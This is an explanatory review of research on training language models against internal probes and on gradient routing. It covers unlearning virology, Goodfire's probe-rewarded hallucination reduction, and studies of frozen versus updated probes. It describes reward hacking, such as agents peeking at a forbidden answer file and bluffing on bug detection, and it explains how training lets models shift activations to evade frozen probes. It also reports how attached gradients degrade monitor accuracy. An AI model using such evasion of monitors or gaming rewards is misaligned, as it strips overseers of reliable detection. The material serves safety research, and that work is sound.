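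The researchers also trained an agent on a random sample of episodes with every ending revealed, which the rules of the problem don't allow. At 10% oversight, this agent needed three to four times as many training steps to match the routed agent, but it eventually scored about 0.2 higher. The routed agent almost never set out for a ghost, but it would walk onto one that lay on the shortest path to a diamond. Nothing in its training had discouraged this. Routing let the researchers separate two habits and remove one, but it couldn't teach the agent to avoid anything.

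The task was also unusually easy to divide. Each expert could produce sensible movements alone, which Cloud and colleagues acknowledge isn't true of network parts in general. They distinguish capabilities, the processing that a behaviour requires, from dispositions, the processing that determines whether the model engages in it. Capabilities may be hard to separate, since a security researcher and a criminal hacker need many of the same skills. Cloud and colleagues expect the disposition to hack to be easier to isolate. But after a developer deletes a disposition, further training could bring it back, and without further training the remaining parts have to handle situations that the deleted part used to handle.

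### Forgetting the trees

The most detailed test of partial labels used 400,000 simple children's stories and a language model with 28 million parameters. A fifth of the stories mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. Cloud and colleagues wanted a model that predicted the other stories well but the tree stories badly, even after someone tried to teach it about trees again.

They called the procedure Expand, Route, Ablate. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers, trained the model from scratch with routing, and deleted the new neurons. They then briefly trained the model on 64 ordinary stories to repair it. The strength of the routing varied from word to word. "Tree", which occurred only in the tree stories, was routed at full strength. "Bird", which was about four times as common in the tree stories as in the others, was routed at roughly 40% strength, and "the" was not routed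 at all.

In the full treatment, the mask value for the original neurons was −0.75, rather than the 0 that would only block the gradient, so those neurons learned to predict "tree" less well while the new neurons learned to predict it better. In the toy network with half the examples labelled, the same value would cut what survives in A from one third to one ninth.

It can also mislead. If every example had a label, $a$ would fall to −3 while $b$ rose to 4, and deleting B would leave a network that suppressed the action instead of one that had never learned it. Cloud and colleagues worried about such a "tug of war", but their preliminary measurements suggested the opposite. Compared with a model that had never seen a tree story, the ablated model did better on the words they had routed and worse on the other words.

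To simulate imperfect supervision, they labelled only a random share of the tree stories and treated the rest as ordinary. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* gives approximate values for the resulting rise in loss on tree stories:

| Share of tree stories labelled | Expand, Route, Ablate | Filtering out the labelled stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 0.5 | about 0.3 |
| 25% | about 0.25 | about 0.15 |

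Filtering is a demanding comparison, because the filtered model never trained on the labelled stories. Routing could beat it only by affecting what the model retained from the unlabelled stories, as absorption predicts, or by damaging the model more generally. Some general damage did occur, since the routed models also got worse on ordinary stories, roughly in proportion to how much data the researchers had routed. In one sample, the characters find a toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy", where the word "tree" is missing and the sentence is no longer grammatical. A control model that went through the same expansion and deletion without routing hardly changed, so routing caused the effect, but this doesn't show how much of the effect was forgetting rather than general damage.

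DEMix did worse than no intervention. Unless every tree story was labelled, deleting the tree expert made the model slightly better at predicting tree stories. The remaining expert had trained on all the unlabelled tree stories as well as the much larger set of ordinary stories.

When every tree story was labelled, routing lost its advantage. Filtering was then the most resistant when Cloud and colleagues retrained each model on 64 tree stories. They also tested a conventional method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of the unwanted data. This method raised loss the most at first, but retraining undid most of the increase. After correcting for general damage, they found that routing was about as resistant to retraining as the conventional method. The case for routing over filtering therefore depends on labels being incomplete, as they normally are in practice.

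### Virology, and a corrected check

The largest of the 2024 experiments trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text and some virology papers. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons.

Deletion alone badly damaged the model, raising the loss by 1.94 nats per token on general text and 1.69 on virology. (The nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss. A rise of 0.1 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability on average.) The researchers then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text and tried to restore its knowledge of virology with 20 steps on two virology documents. Afterward, the loss was still 0.182 nats above its original level on virology and 0.032 above it on general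 text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the measurement lowered the virology figure only to 0.171, so the effect extended well beyond those tokens.

A reader of the paper pointed out that this comparison was uneven. The repair used thousands of fresh passages of general text, while the attempt to restore virology repeated the same two documents. Virology might have looked harder to relearn only because the model had less text to relearn it from. The researchers accepted the criticism and retrained the ablated model on its original mixture of data, including virology, repeating this 12 times with different samples. The loss on general text returned almost to its starting point, but the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 nats higher.

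The corrected figure still supports localisation, since both losses should have recovered at a similar rate if the deletion had affected general and virological knowledge equally. But the remaining gap is only a little over half the original one, and a model has forgotten little virology if it gives the right word in a virology paper about 10% less probability. The researchers overstated the result when they called it "robust removal". Later work has pursued the same aim with better methods and larger models, including work from Anthropic that uses a single training run to approximate several models trained on differently filtered data.

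### Penalising now or intervening later

*Selective modularity*, the agenda that followed in 2025, treats gradient routing as one way to handle bad behaviour detected during training. A developer can penalise the behaviour or filter it out immediately, or can wait until after training and use the detections to find and remove the mechanisms responsible. The agenda compares gradient routing to a teacher who lists the students caught cheating at the midterms, leaves their marks alone, and uses the list to plan the final.

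Penalising bad behaviour immediately is sometimes reasonable. By the agenda's own reasoning, a penalty teaches concealment when the behaviour earns reward and the model can hide it gradually. If either condition is missing, the developer loses little by penalising the behaviour and gains precise control. A formatting error that earns no reward is an obvious candidate for an immediate penalty. It is much riskier to penalise a shortcut that earns full marks on a coding task and that the model can disguise a little better with each attempt.

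Waiting is also risky, because the model is rewarded for the bad behaviour throughout training and may become very good at it. Before the researchers set the gate, the agent in the gridworld had learned to seek ghosts as well as diamonds. If localisation fails in a more capable system, the developer will have a model that has practised the behaviour and no clean way to remove it. Ward and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a trade-off between risks, and note that a developer with several monitors can use some for penalties and others for routing.

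The agenda states the main weakness of its approach: "Supervision of neural network internals is cruder than behavioral training." A penalty can target one kind of output, whereas a mask can only determine which part of the network learns from an example, and that part learns everything the example teaches. The structure developers want may also conflict with how networks naturally learn. When a small image-compressing network trains only on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, its internal code is also good enough to reconstruct 5 to 9. Cloud and colleagues put the two groups of digits in separate halves of such a code, but only by adding a heavy penalty on the size of the activations. The agenda acknowledges that useful structure may reduce performance too much, or may not make models safer even if developers achieve it.

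It also raises the question of how to confirm that an intervention has dealt with behaviour the supervisor can't label. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers knew the true label of every square and every story, so they could measure what was left of the behaviour. A developer without those labels can still test for a deleted capability by trying to train it back into the model. The agenda identifies no comparable test for whether a model will behave well in new situations, and it states that this can't be verified before deployment without further assumptions.

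## The view that internal signals can train a model if they do not fight the task

Gradient routing keeps the supervisor's verdict out of the reward, but gives developers less precise control. Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, think developers may not always have to accept this tradeoff. In essays from February 2026, both argue that scores read from a model's internals might be usable in training under some conditions, and that researchers should find out which ones.

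In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda first argues that critics who accept outputs as a proxy for good behaviour have no grounds for ruling out internals in advance. He points out that final answers and written reasoning both look like ordinary model output, and that it took experiments to show that training on them has different effects. He thinks activations need the same kind of testing.

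He also thinks internals could help with goals that are hard to specify through outputs. A developer may want to know whether a model acted for the right reasons, or whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Two models can give identical answers and still differ on both points.

One commenter on Nanda's essay suggested that developers may already have done something similar. A reward model is a language model that predicts how people would rate an answer. It often ends in a linear layer, which performs the same calculation as a linear probe on the last activations. The commenter called such a model "basically just a probe" and noted that years of training against reward models hadn't obviously ruined interpretability.

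The comparison is arithmetically sound, and the cost formula of Fel and colleagues covers both cases. But a reward model is normally a separate, fixed network that reads the trained model's text. Experience with reward models is therefore weak evidence about probes that read the activations of the model in training. Models also learn to exploit reward models, so the precedent doesn't show that such training is safe.

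### How hard the signal must be to evade

Nanda's second argument is that a model first learns whatever improves the training objective most easily. If the model can do well only by evading the internal signal, the signal has to withstand every method of evasion that training finds. Nanda sees "a much lower bar" when the model can also do well by behaving as intended, because the signal then only has to be harder to evade than the intended behaviour is to learn.

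A study of rewards on outputs makes the difference concrete. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, consider a model that has to say whether a program contains a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it earns $r$ if the input works. If it answers "correct", it earns $b$ without any check. For a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. An honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$, so to a first approximation training favours honesty when

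$$p\,r > b$$

Suppose a probe detects bluffing and the trainer subtracts 0.4 from the reward whenever the probe fires. Let $p = 0.7$ and $r = 1$.

| Task reward for a bluff | Honest attempt | Detected bluff | Undetected bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

When the reward for a bluff is 0.5, even a model that fools the probe completely would get more reward by being honest. When the reward is 1.0, the penalty makes honesty the better choice only while the probe works, and a model that evades the probe gets 0.3 more than an honest one. OpenAI's experiment with penalties on written reasoning was like the second case, because cheating on the coding tasks earned full marks.

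The table also shows a weakness in the argument, because the signal has to meet the lowest standard where the developer needs it least. In the first row, the task reward alone already favours honesty, so the probe only speeds up what training would do anyway. An internal signal is most useful when the good and bad solutions earn about the same reward, so that a small push can decide which one the model learns. This fits Nanda's expectation that these methods will work best at shaping how a model generalises from its training data. His own evidence is modest, as he says that ablating unwanted concepts during training "seems to somewhat work".

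Average payoffs don't determine the outcome either, because the model's skill changes during training. Bottman and Oblomkov trained small language models on logic problems, buggy code and school mathematics, and honesty never collapsed in runs where $pr/b$ started above 1. When it started just below 1, the result depended on whether the model became good at honest answers before bluffing replaced them. On one logic task with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs. Honesty collapsed in all four control runs, where the reward for honest answers was random with the same average at the start, so the model gained nothing by improving.

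On a harder logic task, none of the three runs that began at a ratio of 0.92 stayed honest. Three others began with a larger reward for honest answers, then switched to the 0.92 ratio, and remained at least 67% honest. A higher ratio isn't always better, though, because at a ratio of 3, two code models labelled about half of all correct programs as buggy. None of these rewards used a probe, but the results suggest that before penalising a behaviour through an internal signal, developers should make sure the model is competent at the alternative.

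### Taking the pirate out of the gradient

McGrath reaches a similar conclusion from how training works. His principle is "not fighting backprop", meaning that an intervention should change what training pushes the model to learn instead of blocking something the data still push it to learn. In his example of a failure, a model trained on text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate.

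Goodfire can estimate how much each concept contributes to an update. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates an activation as the sum of a few concept directions, many of which researchers can label. If concept $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_{i,t}$ at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the activation there, the estimate is the average over tokens of

$$a_{i,t}\,(v_i \cdot g_t)$$

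For the pirate text, the concepts with large values include arithmetic and pirate speech, as well as things nobody meant to teach, such as encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

The obvious way to keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate is to delete the pirate component of the gradient. If $v$ is the pirate direction, scaled to length 1, the trainer replaces $g$ with

$$g' = g - (g \cdot v)\,v$$

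McGrath reports that this fails because the data still reward pirate speech and many parts of the network can produce it. He explains in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that if the trainer removes the direction halfway through the network, the model uses a later layer to produce it.

The toy network with modules A and B shows why. If the trainer blocks all updates to A, the error stays large until B's contribution alone reaches 1, so B learns the habit instead and the finished network talks like a pirate as much as ever. Gradient routing also blocks updates, but the trainer knows which part of the network learned the behavior and deletes that part afterwards.

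The alternative is to make it unnecessary for the model to learn the unwanted behaviour. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the behaviour during training, then removes the instruction afterwards. Suppose that a model gives pirate speech a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. The loss on pirate speech in the training data is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ without the instruction and $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.1$ with it, so training with the instruction does very little to make the weights favour pirate speech. Preventative steering does the same by adding a direction to the activations.

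*Anatomy of Post-Training* tested this idea by rewriting 5% of the training examples for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to teach it traits such as overconfidence. Inoculation prompts, steering and a penalty on a concept score all substantially reduced the traits. Removing the affected words from the training data was less reliable when a trait was spread thinly over a whole answer. The penalty does change the objective, but it is meant to cancel an accidental reward for the trait, and it stops doing so if the concept score becomes inaccurate.

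### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's main evidence that a probe's score can serve as a reward comes from an attempt to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. Aaditya Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire chose this problem because checking facts is slow and expensive, while a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is true.

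They sampled four answers to each of about 20,000 prompts requiring long factual answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter Google model. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims and looked them up on the web. It judged 65% of about five million claims to be supported and 23% unsupported, and could not classify the rest as either. A typical answer contained 65 claims, of which 15 were unsupported.

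The researchers then trained four probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini's judgments at much lower cost. The probes were small networks that used attention to combine information from many tokens.

| Probe | What it estimates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Which words belong to the same claim | Monitoring |
| Classification | Whether the claim is false | Monitoring |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error without adding another | Reward |
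| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right part of the claim | Reward |

In each round of training, the current model wrote answers. A frozen copy of the original Gemma read them, and the monitoring probes used the copy's activations to flag claims that were probably false. The model then received each flagged claim in a separate context, chose whether to maintain, correct or retract it, and wrote a short passage doing so. It made 32 attempts per claim. The frozen copy read each attempt, and the matching reward probe scored it. Training made the attempts that scored above their group's average more likely.

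The frozen copy also judged whether each attempt passed some other checks, and the probe's score counted only if it did. An illegible attempt earned −0.2, and one that was vague or left the claim in place earned nothing. A good correction could earn up to 0.95, and a retraction about two thirds as much, because retractions are easier to write. A KL penalty discouraged unnatural text, but the researchers replaced its reference model with the current one every 192 steps, which allowed some gradual change. Training lasted 360 steps. Scoring the first 300 cost about \$3,800 in computing, compared with an estimated \$344,000 for using Gemini and web search as the reward.

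The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 prompts that the researchers had kept out of training. This figure describes the trained model working together with the probes. For each flagged claim, the system sampled 32 passages and used the reward probes to pick the best, then inserted it into the answer before the model continued. The reduction has three sources:

| Source | Contribution |
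|---|---|
| The model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 points |
| Inserted passages make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 points |
| Inserted passages correct or retract the flagged claims | 13 points |

Only the first of these, a fall from about 17.5 to 15.8 false claims per answer, would remain if someone used the trained model without the probes. The system's design also accounts for much of the largest source, since Goodfire found that inserting passages written by the untrained model already made the rest of its answers 24.9% less prone to hallucination.

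When the probes correctly flagged a false claim, the original model fixed or properly retracted it on a single attempt about 17% of the time, compared with about 52% after training, according to Gemini. The number of claims per answer stayed at about 63.5, so the model didn't improve by saying less. Scores on most standard benchmarks hardly changed, but MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

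Training also had the unwanted effect of making the model abandon true claims more often. The probes mistakenly flag about one true claim per answer. The original model stood by such a claim in roughly 37% of cases, and the trained model almost never did, because the reward gave no credit for maintaining a claim, even a true one. The 58% figure already counts each abandoned true claim as a new hallucination, so these errors don't inflate it. But they are a small example of a model learning what its reward favored, through a flaw in the reward's design unrelated to the probes' accuracy.

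### Whether the probes still worked

The model could have evaded the reward probes in two ways, and the experiment provides evidence on both. First, it could have learned to write passages that the frozen copy misread as good corrections. Gemini's verdicts are evidence against this, because the share of flagged claims that it judged properly handled rose as training progressed. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, McGrath argues that a model could hardly fool both the probes and Gemini, since it would have to predict what a stronger model would find on the web. However, Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so any systematic mistakes in its judgments would affect both the reward and the evaluation. The researchers audited samples by hand to reduce this risk.

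Training could also have changed the model's activations so much that the probes no longer worked on them. To test this, the researchers used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 passages, first with activations from the original model and then with activations from the trained one. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same. The monitoring probes caught about 62% of false claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's. Of the claims they flagged in the trained model's answers, 88% were false. Goodfire concludes that in this setup "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations".

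That conclusion goes a little further than the test supports. The reward depended on the frozen copy's activations, so training did not reward the model for changing its own. The result shows that the probes survived the side effects of training, but training never put direct pressure on them. Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, later reported that the original probe stayed largely reliable in other tasks when no gradient flowed through its score.

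Goodfire's researchers call the experiment "only a first data point" and warn that more optimisation might make the probes easier for the model to evade. McGrath has said that when Goodfire trained the model too hard, its text became incoherent before the probes failed, so the team stopped. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long the probes would keep working in a run that stayed coherent for longer.

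Most importantly, the experiment was an easy test, because nothing in the reward encouraged the model to keep a false claim, and a model can easily learn to admit uncertainty. In the interview, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, suggested how the test might become harder. In ordinary training, people rate answers and may prefer a confident answer to an honest admission of ignorance, in which case a probe that penalised hallucinations would compete with another part of the reward. McGrath agreed that this would be a good experiment. It would test the principle much better than the original did, because it would measure how strong the competing reward can become before the model starts to evade the probe.

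Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells interpretability tools and services, with contracts that start at over a million dollars, and raised \$150 million in early 2026 at a valuation of \$1.25 billion. Balsam argues that the business gives Goodfire a reason to be careful, since it also sells monitoring and would lose that product if training ruined the monitors. But McGrath has written that Goodfire has other ways to modify gradients, which training "has not routed around in our experiments so far", and said in the interview that the company was withholding some techniques, partly for commercial reasons and partly in case they proved dangerous. Goodfire has published the hallucination method in detail, so outsiders can check that technique but not any it hasn't published.

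### The comparison with human rewards

Byrnes argues that the brain updates beliefs and desires separately, which gives some independent support for keeping the reader apart from what the reward changes. He summarises the benefit as "the loop doesn't close".

Goodfire breaks the loop at a different point, by running its probes on a frozen copy. The reward changes the student but not the network the probes read. Byrnes's later correction also applies here, because the reward still reinforces any passage that happens to fool the probes.

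Byrnes doesn't consider the human version especially robust. He thinks people often learn to avoid situations and thoughts that set off an unpleasant social reaction. They may still understand that someone is angry with them, but the understanding no longer triggers the feeling. Similarly, a model that evaded a probe might keep an accurate internal record of what it was doing, in a form the probe couldn't read. The human case shows that rewards based on internal signals can produce real concern for others, but not that they do so reliably.

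### Different tools for training and testing

Even if a training signal works, an auditor still needs a way to check the result. Goodfire proposes training with fast tools, including sparse autoencoders, and testing the finished model with slower ones, namely activation oracles and AI agents. This separation is meant to keep the test independent of the training.

Cost is only one reason for this division. The main danger is that training will move a concept into a form too complicated for a simple tool to find. A more flexible tool might still find it, which is why McGrath puts most of his hope in oracles and agents.

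This plan has a problem because Goodfire's most successful tools all assume that concepts are stored as separate directions. Sparse autoencoders look for such directions, but language models tend to arrange some concepts in other shapes, such as the ring of days of the week that McGrath describes in his interview. A sparse autoencoder can record the days as seven unrelated items and miss the ring. If training pushed an unwanted concept into a shape like this, tools that look for single directions could all miss it, no matter how many of them the auditor had kept back. An agent that relied on those tools for evidence could miss it too.

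To measure whether two tools are independent enough, researchers could train one model against the first tool and another model without it, then check whether the second tool is less accurate on the model trained against the first tool. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that before anyone used these methods on a leading model, he would want serious auditing games, in which investigators try to find a problem that someone has planted in a model. He would want auditors to do at least as well as they would have without the new training. At the time of the interview, he didn't think the science was ready for that. Balsam advised against using the methods to make models less deceptive, and said there might be some purposes for which nobody should ever use them.

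Nanda hopes that internal signals will help where outputs can't reveal a model's reasons, but the hallucination experiment was convincing largely because Gemini could look up the answers. A developer who trained a model not to deceive would have no such source, and would have to rely on the remaining internal tools to tell whether the training had worked.

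## Does it matter how the probe's score reaches the weights?

Goodfire's hallucination experiment used a detached score from a frozen reader. A trainer can instead attach the score, and can either freeze the probe or update it as the model changes. Two papers from late 2026 compare these options, partly on the same models and data.

### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, published in September, used attached scores as the only signal for training a model towards harmless answers. Libon and colleagues needed models that would comply with harmful requests, so they chose Mistral 7B Instruct, which had never learned to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had deleted the direction that produces refusals. Training ran for up to 50 updates. At each update, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts,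 and the probe scored every token of its answers from the activations at one middle layer. A token's score stops contributing to the hinge loss once it reaches −1.

With a frozen probe, this loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40, for both models and every type of probe. Updating the probe after each step changed this result completely. Harmfulness is scored by StrongREJECT, an automated grader that gives 0 to a refusal or a useless answer and 1 to a fully useful harmful one. The table gives scores on 40 harmful prompts that were not used to choose which version of each model to keep.

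| Probe during training | Mistral, one linear probe | Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | Llama, one linear probe | Llama, 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Updated from its current coefficients | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Replaced by a new probe each time | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scores 0.09. The type of probe mattered much less than whether it was updated as the model changed.

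The frozen probes failed because the model moved its activations for harmful and harmless answers together across the probe's fixed boundary. Libon and colleagues saw this happen in the first few updates, and the two kinds of answer remained easy to separate. Suppose harmful tokens score 2 and harmless ones −2. If the model shifts all its activations so that every score falls by 3, harmful tokens score −1 and the loss is zero, but the gap between the two is unchanged.

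Updating the probe cancels such a shift by moving the boundary back between the two groups, to −3 on the old scale, so harmful tokens score 2 again. The model can then keep its loss down only by writing fewer harmful answers, continually moving its activations faster than the probe can follow, or making the two kinds of text harder to tell apart. By the end of training, some probes had turned nearly 90 degrees from their starting direction as they followed the activations.

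However, each update uses the same 1,500 labelled answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset, and recomputes how the current model represents them. The probe never gets labels for what the model now writes, so harmful answers unlike those examples could still score well.

### Harmless answers that are often useless

The updated probes made the models less harmful without teaching them to refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. When a user asked for a bomb tutorial, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. When asked for a strategy for posting fake reviews, it produced a numbered list containing only the numbers. Some answers appeared to comply but contained only placeholders, and a large share, especially from Mistral, repeated themselves or became incoherent.

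StrongREJECT gives gibberish a low score, so the figures in the table partly measure how often the model broke down on these prompts. These breakdowns follow from the loss, which penalises harmful activations without specifying a good answer. They may be acceptable to a developer concerned only with misuse, but they are poor evidence that the model acquired better values. The versions that Libon and colleagues selected still kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and refused at most 6% of safe prompts that sounded dangerous.

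The new behaviour withstood one attack but not another. Deleting the refusal direction raised the ordinary Llama's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by no more than 0.07, which makes sense because those models didn't rely on refusing. Further training on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of the model trained with 16 non-linear probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama's rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. Libon and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the extra training overwrote a small adjustment to a model that was still harmful underneath.

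The results on honesty look better. They trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against updated probes at 16 layers and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure a model to contradict the answers it gives when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with linear probes, 0.70 with sets of non-linear probes and 0.75 with sets of linear probes, and the answers stayed coherent. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and a declassified memo, while a trained version objected that the fossil evidence for the dinosaur was overwhelming.

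These gains are probably slightly overstated, because each score has a standard error of about 0.05 and the best version was chosen using the same 100 prompts that produced the scores. The honesty runs had no frozen probe for comparison, so the evidence that updating the probe matters comes only from the harmfulness runs.

### Attached and detached scores in a game with a forbidden file

All these scores were attached. In November, Fel and colleagues compared attached with detached scores on a task that rewards cheating. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, to play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range that contained the target and told the model not to open a separate file that held the exact number. A solution earned 1 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second, and failure earned 0, whether or not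 the model had opened the file.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the peeking rate from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. To prevent this, Fel and colleagues scored each attempt by how strongly its activations pointed along a direction for prohibited actions, using the highest value at any token. They then compared it with the other attempts in its group of 32. If $s$ is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt exceeded the group's average score, its reward became

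$$r' = r - \lambda_g s$$

where the strength $\lambda_g$ was at most 0.4. An attempt 1.5 standard deviations above average could therefore lose 0.6, more than half of what a perfect solution earned.

They tried an attached score, a detached score, and a detached score from a frozen reader, the larger model Qwen3.6-35B. All three suppressed peeking within about ten updates, and the trained models solved 96% to 98% of puzzles honestly. These figures are averages over three runs with different random seeds. Penalising a random direction had no effect, and discarding the attempts that peeked worked in only one of three runs.

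Before training, the original probe distinguished prohibited from permitted file access with a balanced accuracy of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. After 150 updates with an attached score, its accuracy was 0.57, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for the other variants. A newly fitted probe reached 0.97 or 0.98 in every case. Although the model had stopped cheating after attached training, a developer still using the original probe would have done little better than guessing whether file access was prohibited.

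The probe also got worse when its score was detached, with accuracy falling to between 0.87 and 0.90, which means it made at least five times as many errors as before. But its accuracy fell much further, to 0.57, when the gradient passed through it. This supports Nanda's guess that training is less dangerous when no gradient passes through the probe. One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* had guessed the opposite, that a reward would teach the model to evade many probes, while a direct gradient would probably break only the probe it passed through. In Countdown, the detached rewards didn't break any probe as thoroughly as the direct gradient did, and newly fitted probes worked equally well after both kinds of training.

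The task made good behaviour easy to learn. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model that noticed this could get full reward without opening the file. The penalty also shrinks when the attempts in a group get similar rewards, so it must have weakened as nearly all attempts came to succeed. A task that rewarded honesty less than cheating would have been a harder test of all three scores.

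The effect of the internal penalty carried over to chess, which the models hadn't trained on. Fel and colleagues gave each model 512 puzzles along with a forbidden file containing the best move. The original model read the file in 30% of episodes and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, it read the file in 99% and solved 1% honestly. Every model trained with an internal penalty read it in at most 0.4%. These models solved between 48% and 60% honestly when the score came from their own activations, and 71% with the frozen reader. Chess and Countdown used the same kind of forbidden file, so this is evidence that the models learned to avoid more than one particular file, but perhaps only files of that kind.

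### The harmlessness comparison

In Countdown, the task itself rewarded good answers. Fel and colleagues then studied the harmlessness problem, where the internal score was the whole reward and only a KL penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. They used the same two models as Libon and colleagues and compared their method with an attached, updated probe.

Their method used a detached score from a frozen copy of the original model. The score was measured along the difference between that copy's average activations on harmful and safe answers. The table gives results for Mistral first and Llama second. The last column gives the original probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful answer above a randomly chosen harmless one.

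| Training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Safe prompts answered, set not used for selection | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 / 0.71 | 98% / 98% | 91% / 89% | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Attached score, updated probe | 0.16 / 0.19 | 98% / 90% | 91% / 86% | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Detached score, frozen reader | 0.01 / 0.01 | 80% / 86% | 67% / 81% | 0.84 / 0.85 |

The frozen reader nearly eliminated harmful answers and preserved the original probe, but the trained models refused 14% to 20% of safe prompts. Mistral failed to answer a third of the safe prompts that weren't used to choose between versions.

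These results need more caution than the Countdown ones. Each setting ran with only one seed, and Fel and colleagues were comparing their own method with a rival's. They picked the least harmful version that kept 95% of the original model's ability and answered at least 80% of safe prompts. Their Mistral model answered exactly 80%, so a stricter limit would have ruled it out. They also tuned more settings for their own method, including how many answers to sample per prompt, but for the rival's they varied only the strength of the loss. Their method did reach a harmfulness of 0.09 or less at every strength from 0.25 to 3 on both models, so its advantage on that measure didn't depend on choosing one particular strength.

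The two methods also differ in the kind of probe they use (a trained one or a difference of averages), in whether it reads the model in training or a frozen copy, and in whether gradients pass through it. Fel and colleagues separated these factors with further runs. Taking the difference of averages from the model in training instead of the frozen copy had little effect over 50 updates, as long as the score stayed detached. Using the rival's kind of probe as a detached reward kept the original probe's AUROC at 0.84 to 0.86. But when they started from a loss that worked only through the text and added an attached score from a fixed probe, the AUROC dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

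Together with Countdown, this is good evidence that the attached gradient does the most damage to the original probe. Lowering every score by the same amount can defeat a frozen probe's threshold, but it leaves the scores in the same order and so can't lower the AUROC. Training must therefore also have changed which answers the probe ranked as most harmful.

The two groups differ on how much the updated probe reduces usefulness. Libon and colleagues report refusals on at most 6% of safe prompts. In the replication, the updated probe had cut harmfulness to between 0.05 and 0.07 by update 50, but the models then answered only 36% to 52% of safe prompts. The versions in the table come from settings and points in training that avoided this drop in answers. One possible explanation for the difference is that Libon and colleagues counted refusals while Fel and colleagues counted answers, so disrupted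 text would lower the answer rate without raising the refusal rate. The replication also trained on 32 harmful prompts per update, while the original used eight harmful and eight harmless ones.

### Which words take the blame

A detached reward has to be assigned to particular tokens, and the choice of tokens had a large effect. Fel and colleagues penalized each token for the harm in the tokens that followed, multiplying that harm by a factor $\gamma$ for each step further away. The penalty therefore extends about $1/(1-\gamma)$ tokens ahead, or ten tokens when $\gamma = 0.9$.

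Looking ahead one to ten tokens gave a typical harmfulness of 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for a hundred tokens. The gap was wider when a user forced the answer to begin with a few words of compliance, with harmfulness of 0.05 to 0.12 for the shortest horizons and 0.33 to 0.47 for the longest. Fel and colleagues explain that a long horizon spreads the blame over the whole opening of an answer, including words the model didn't choose. None of this affected the original probe.

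The choice of direction mattered against the same attack. With everything else equal, the difference of averages reduced harmfulness to 0.04 on Mistral and 0.02 on Llama, while linear probes and the sets of probes from the September paper left it between 0.31 and 0.44. Training a probe finds whatever best separates its examples, which may differ from the direction in which activations move as an answer becomes more harmful, so a better detector may not provide a better reward.

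### How far the results conflict with Nanda's prediction

Nanda had predicted that updating a probe during training would probably make the method more effective, but would damage interpretability more than freezing it. He expected that developers who trained against a frozen probe could simply fit another one afterward.

The first prediction was right. Both groups found that attached training against a frozen probe barely works, and that updating the probe fixes this. In the replication by Fel and colleagues, harmfulness stalled between 0.53 and 0.62 with a frozen probe.

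The second has done badly so far. Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the finished models and compared them with the original models' probes, which had an AUROC of 0.88 or 0.89.

| Probe during training | AUROC of a newly fitted probe |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Updated from its current coefficients | 0.85 to 0.90 |
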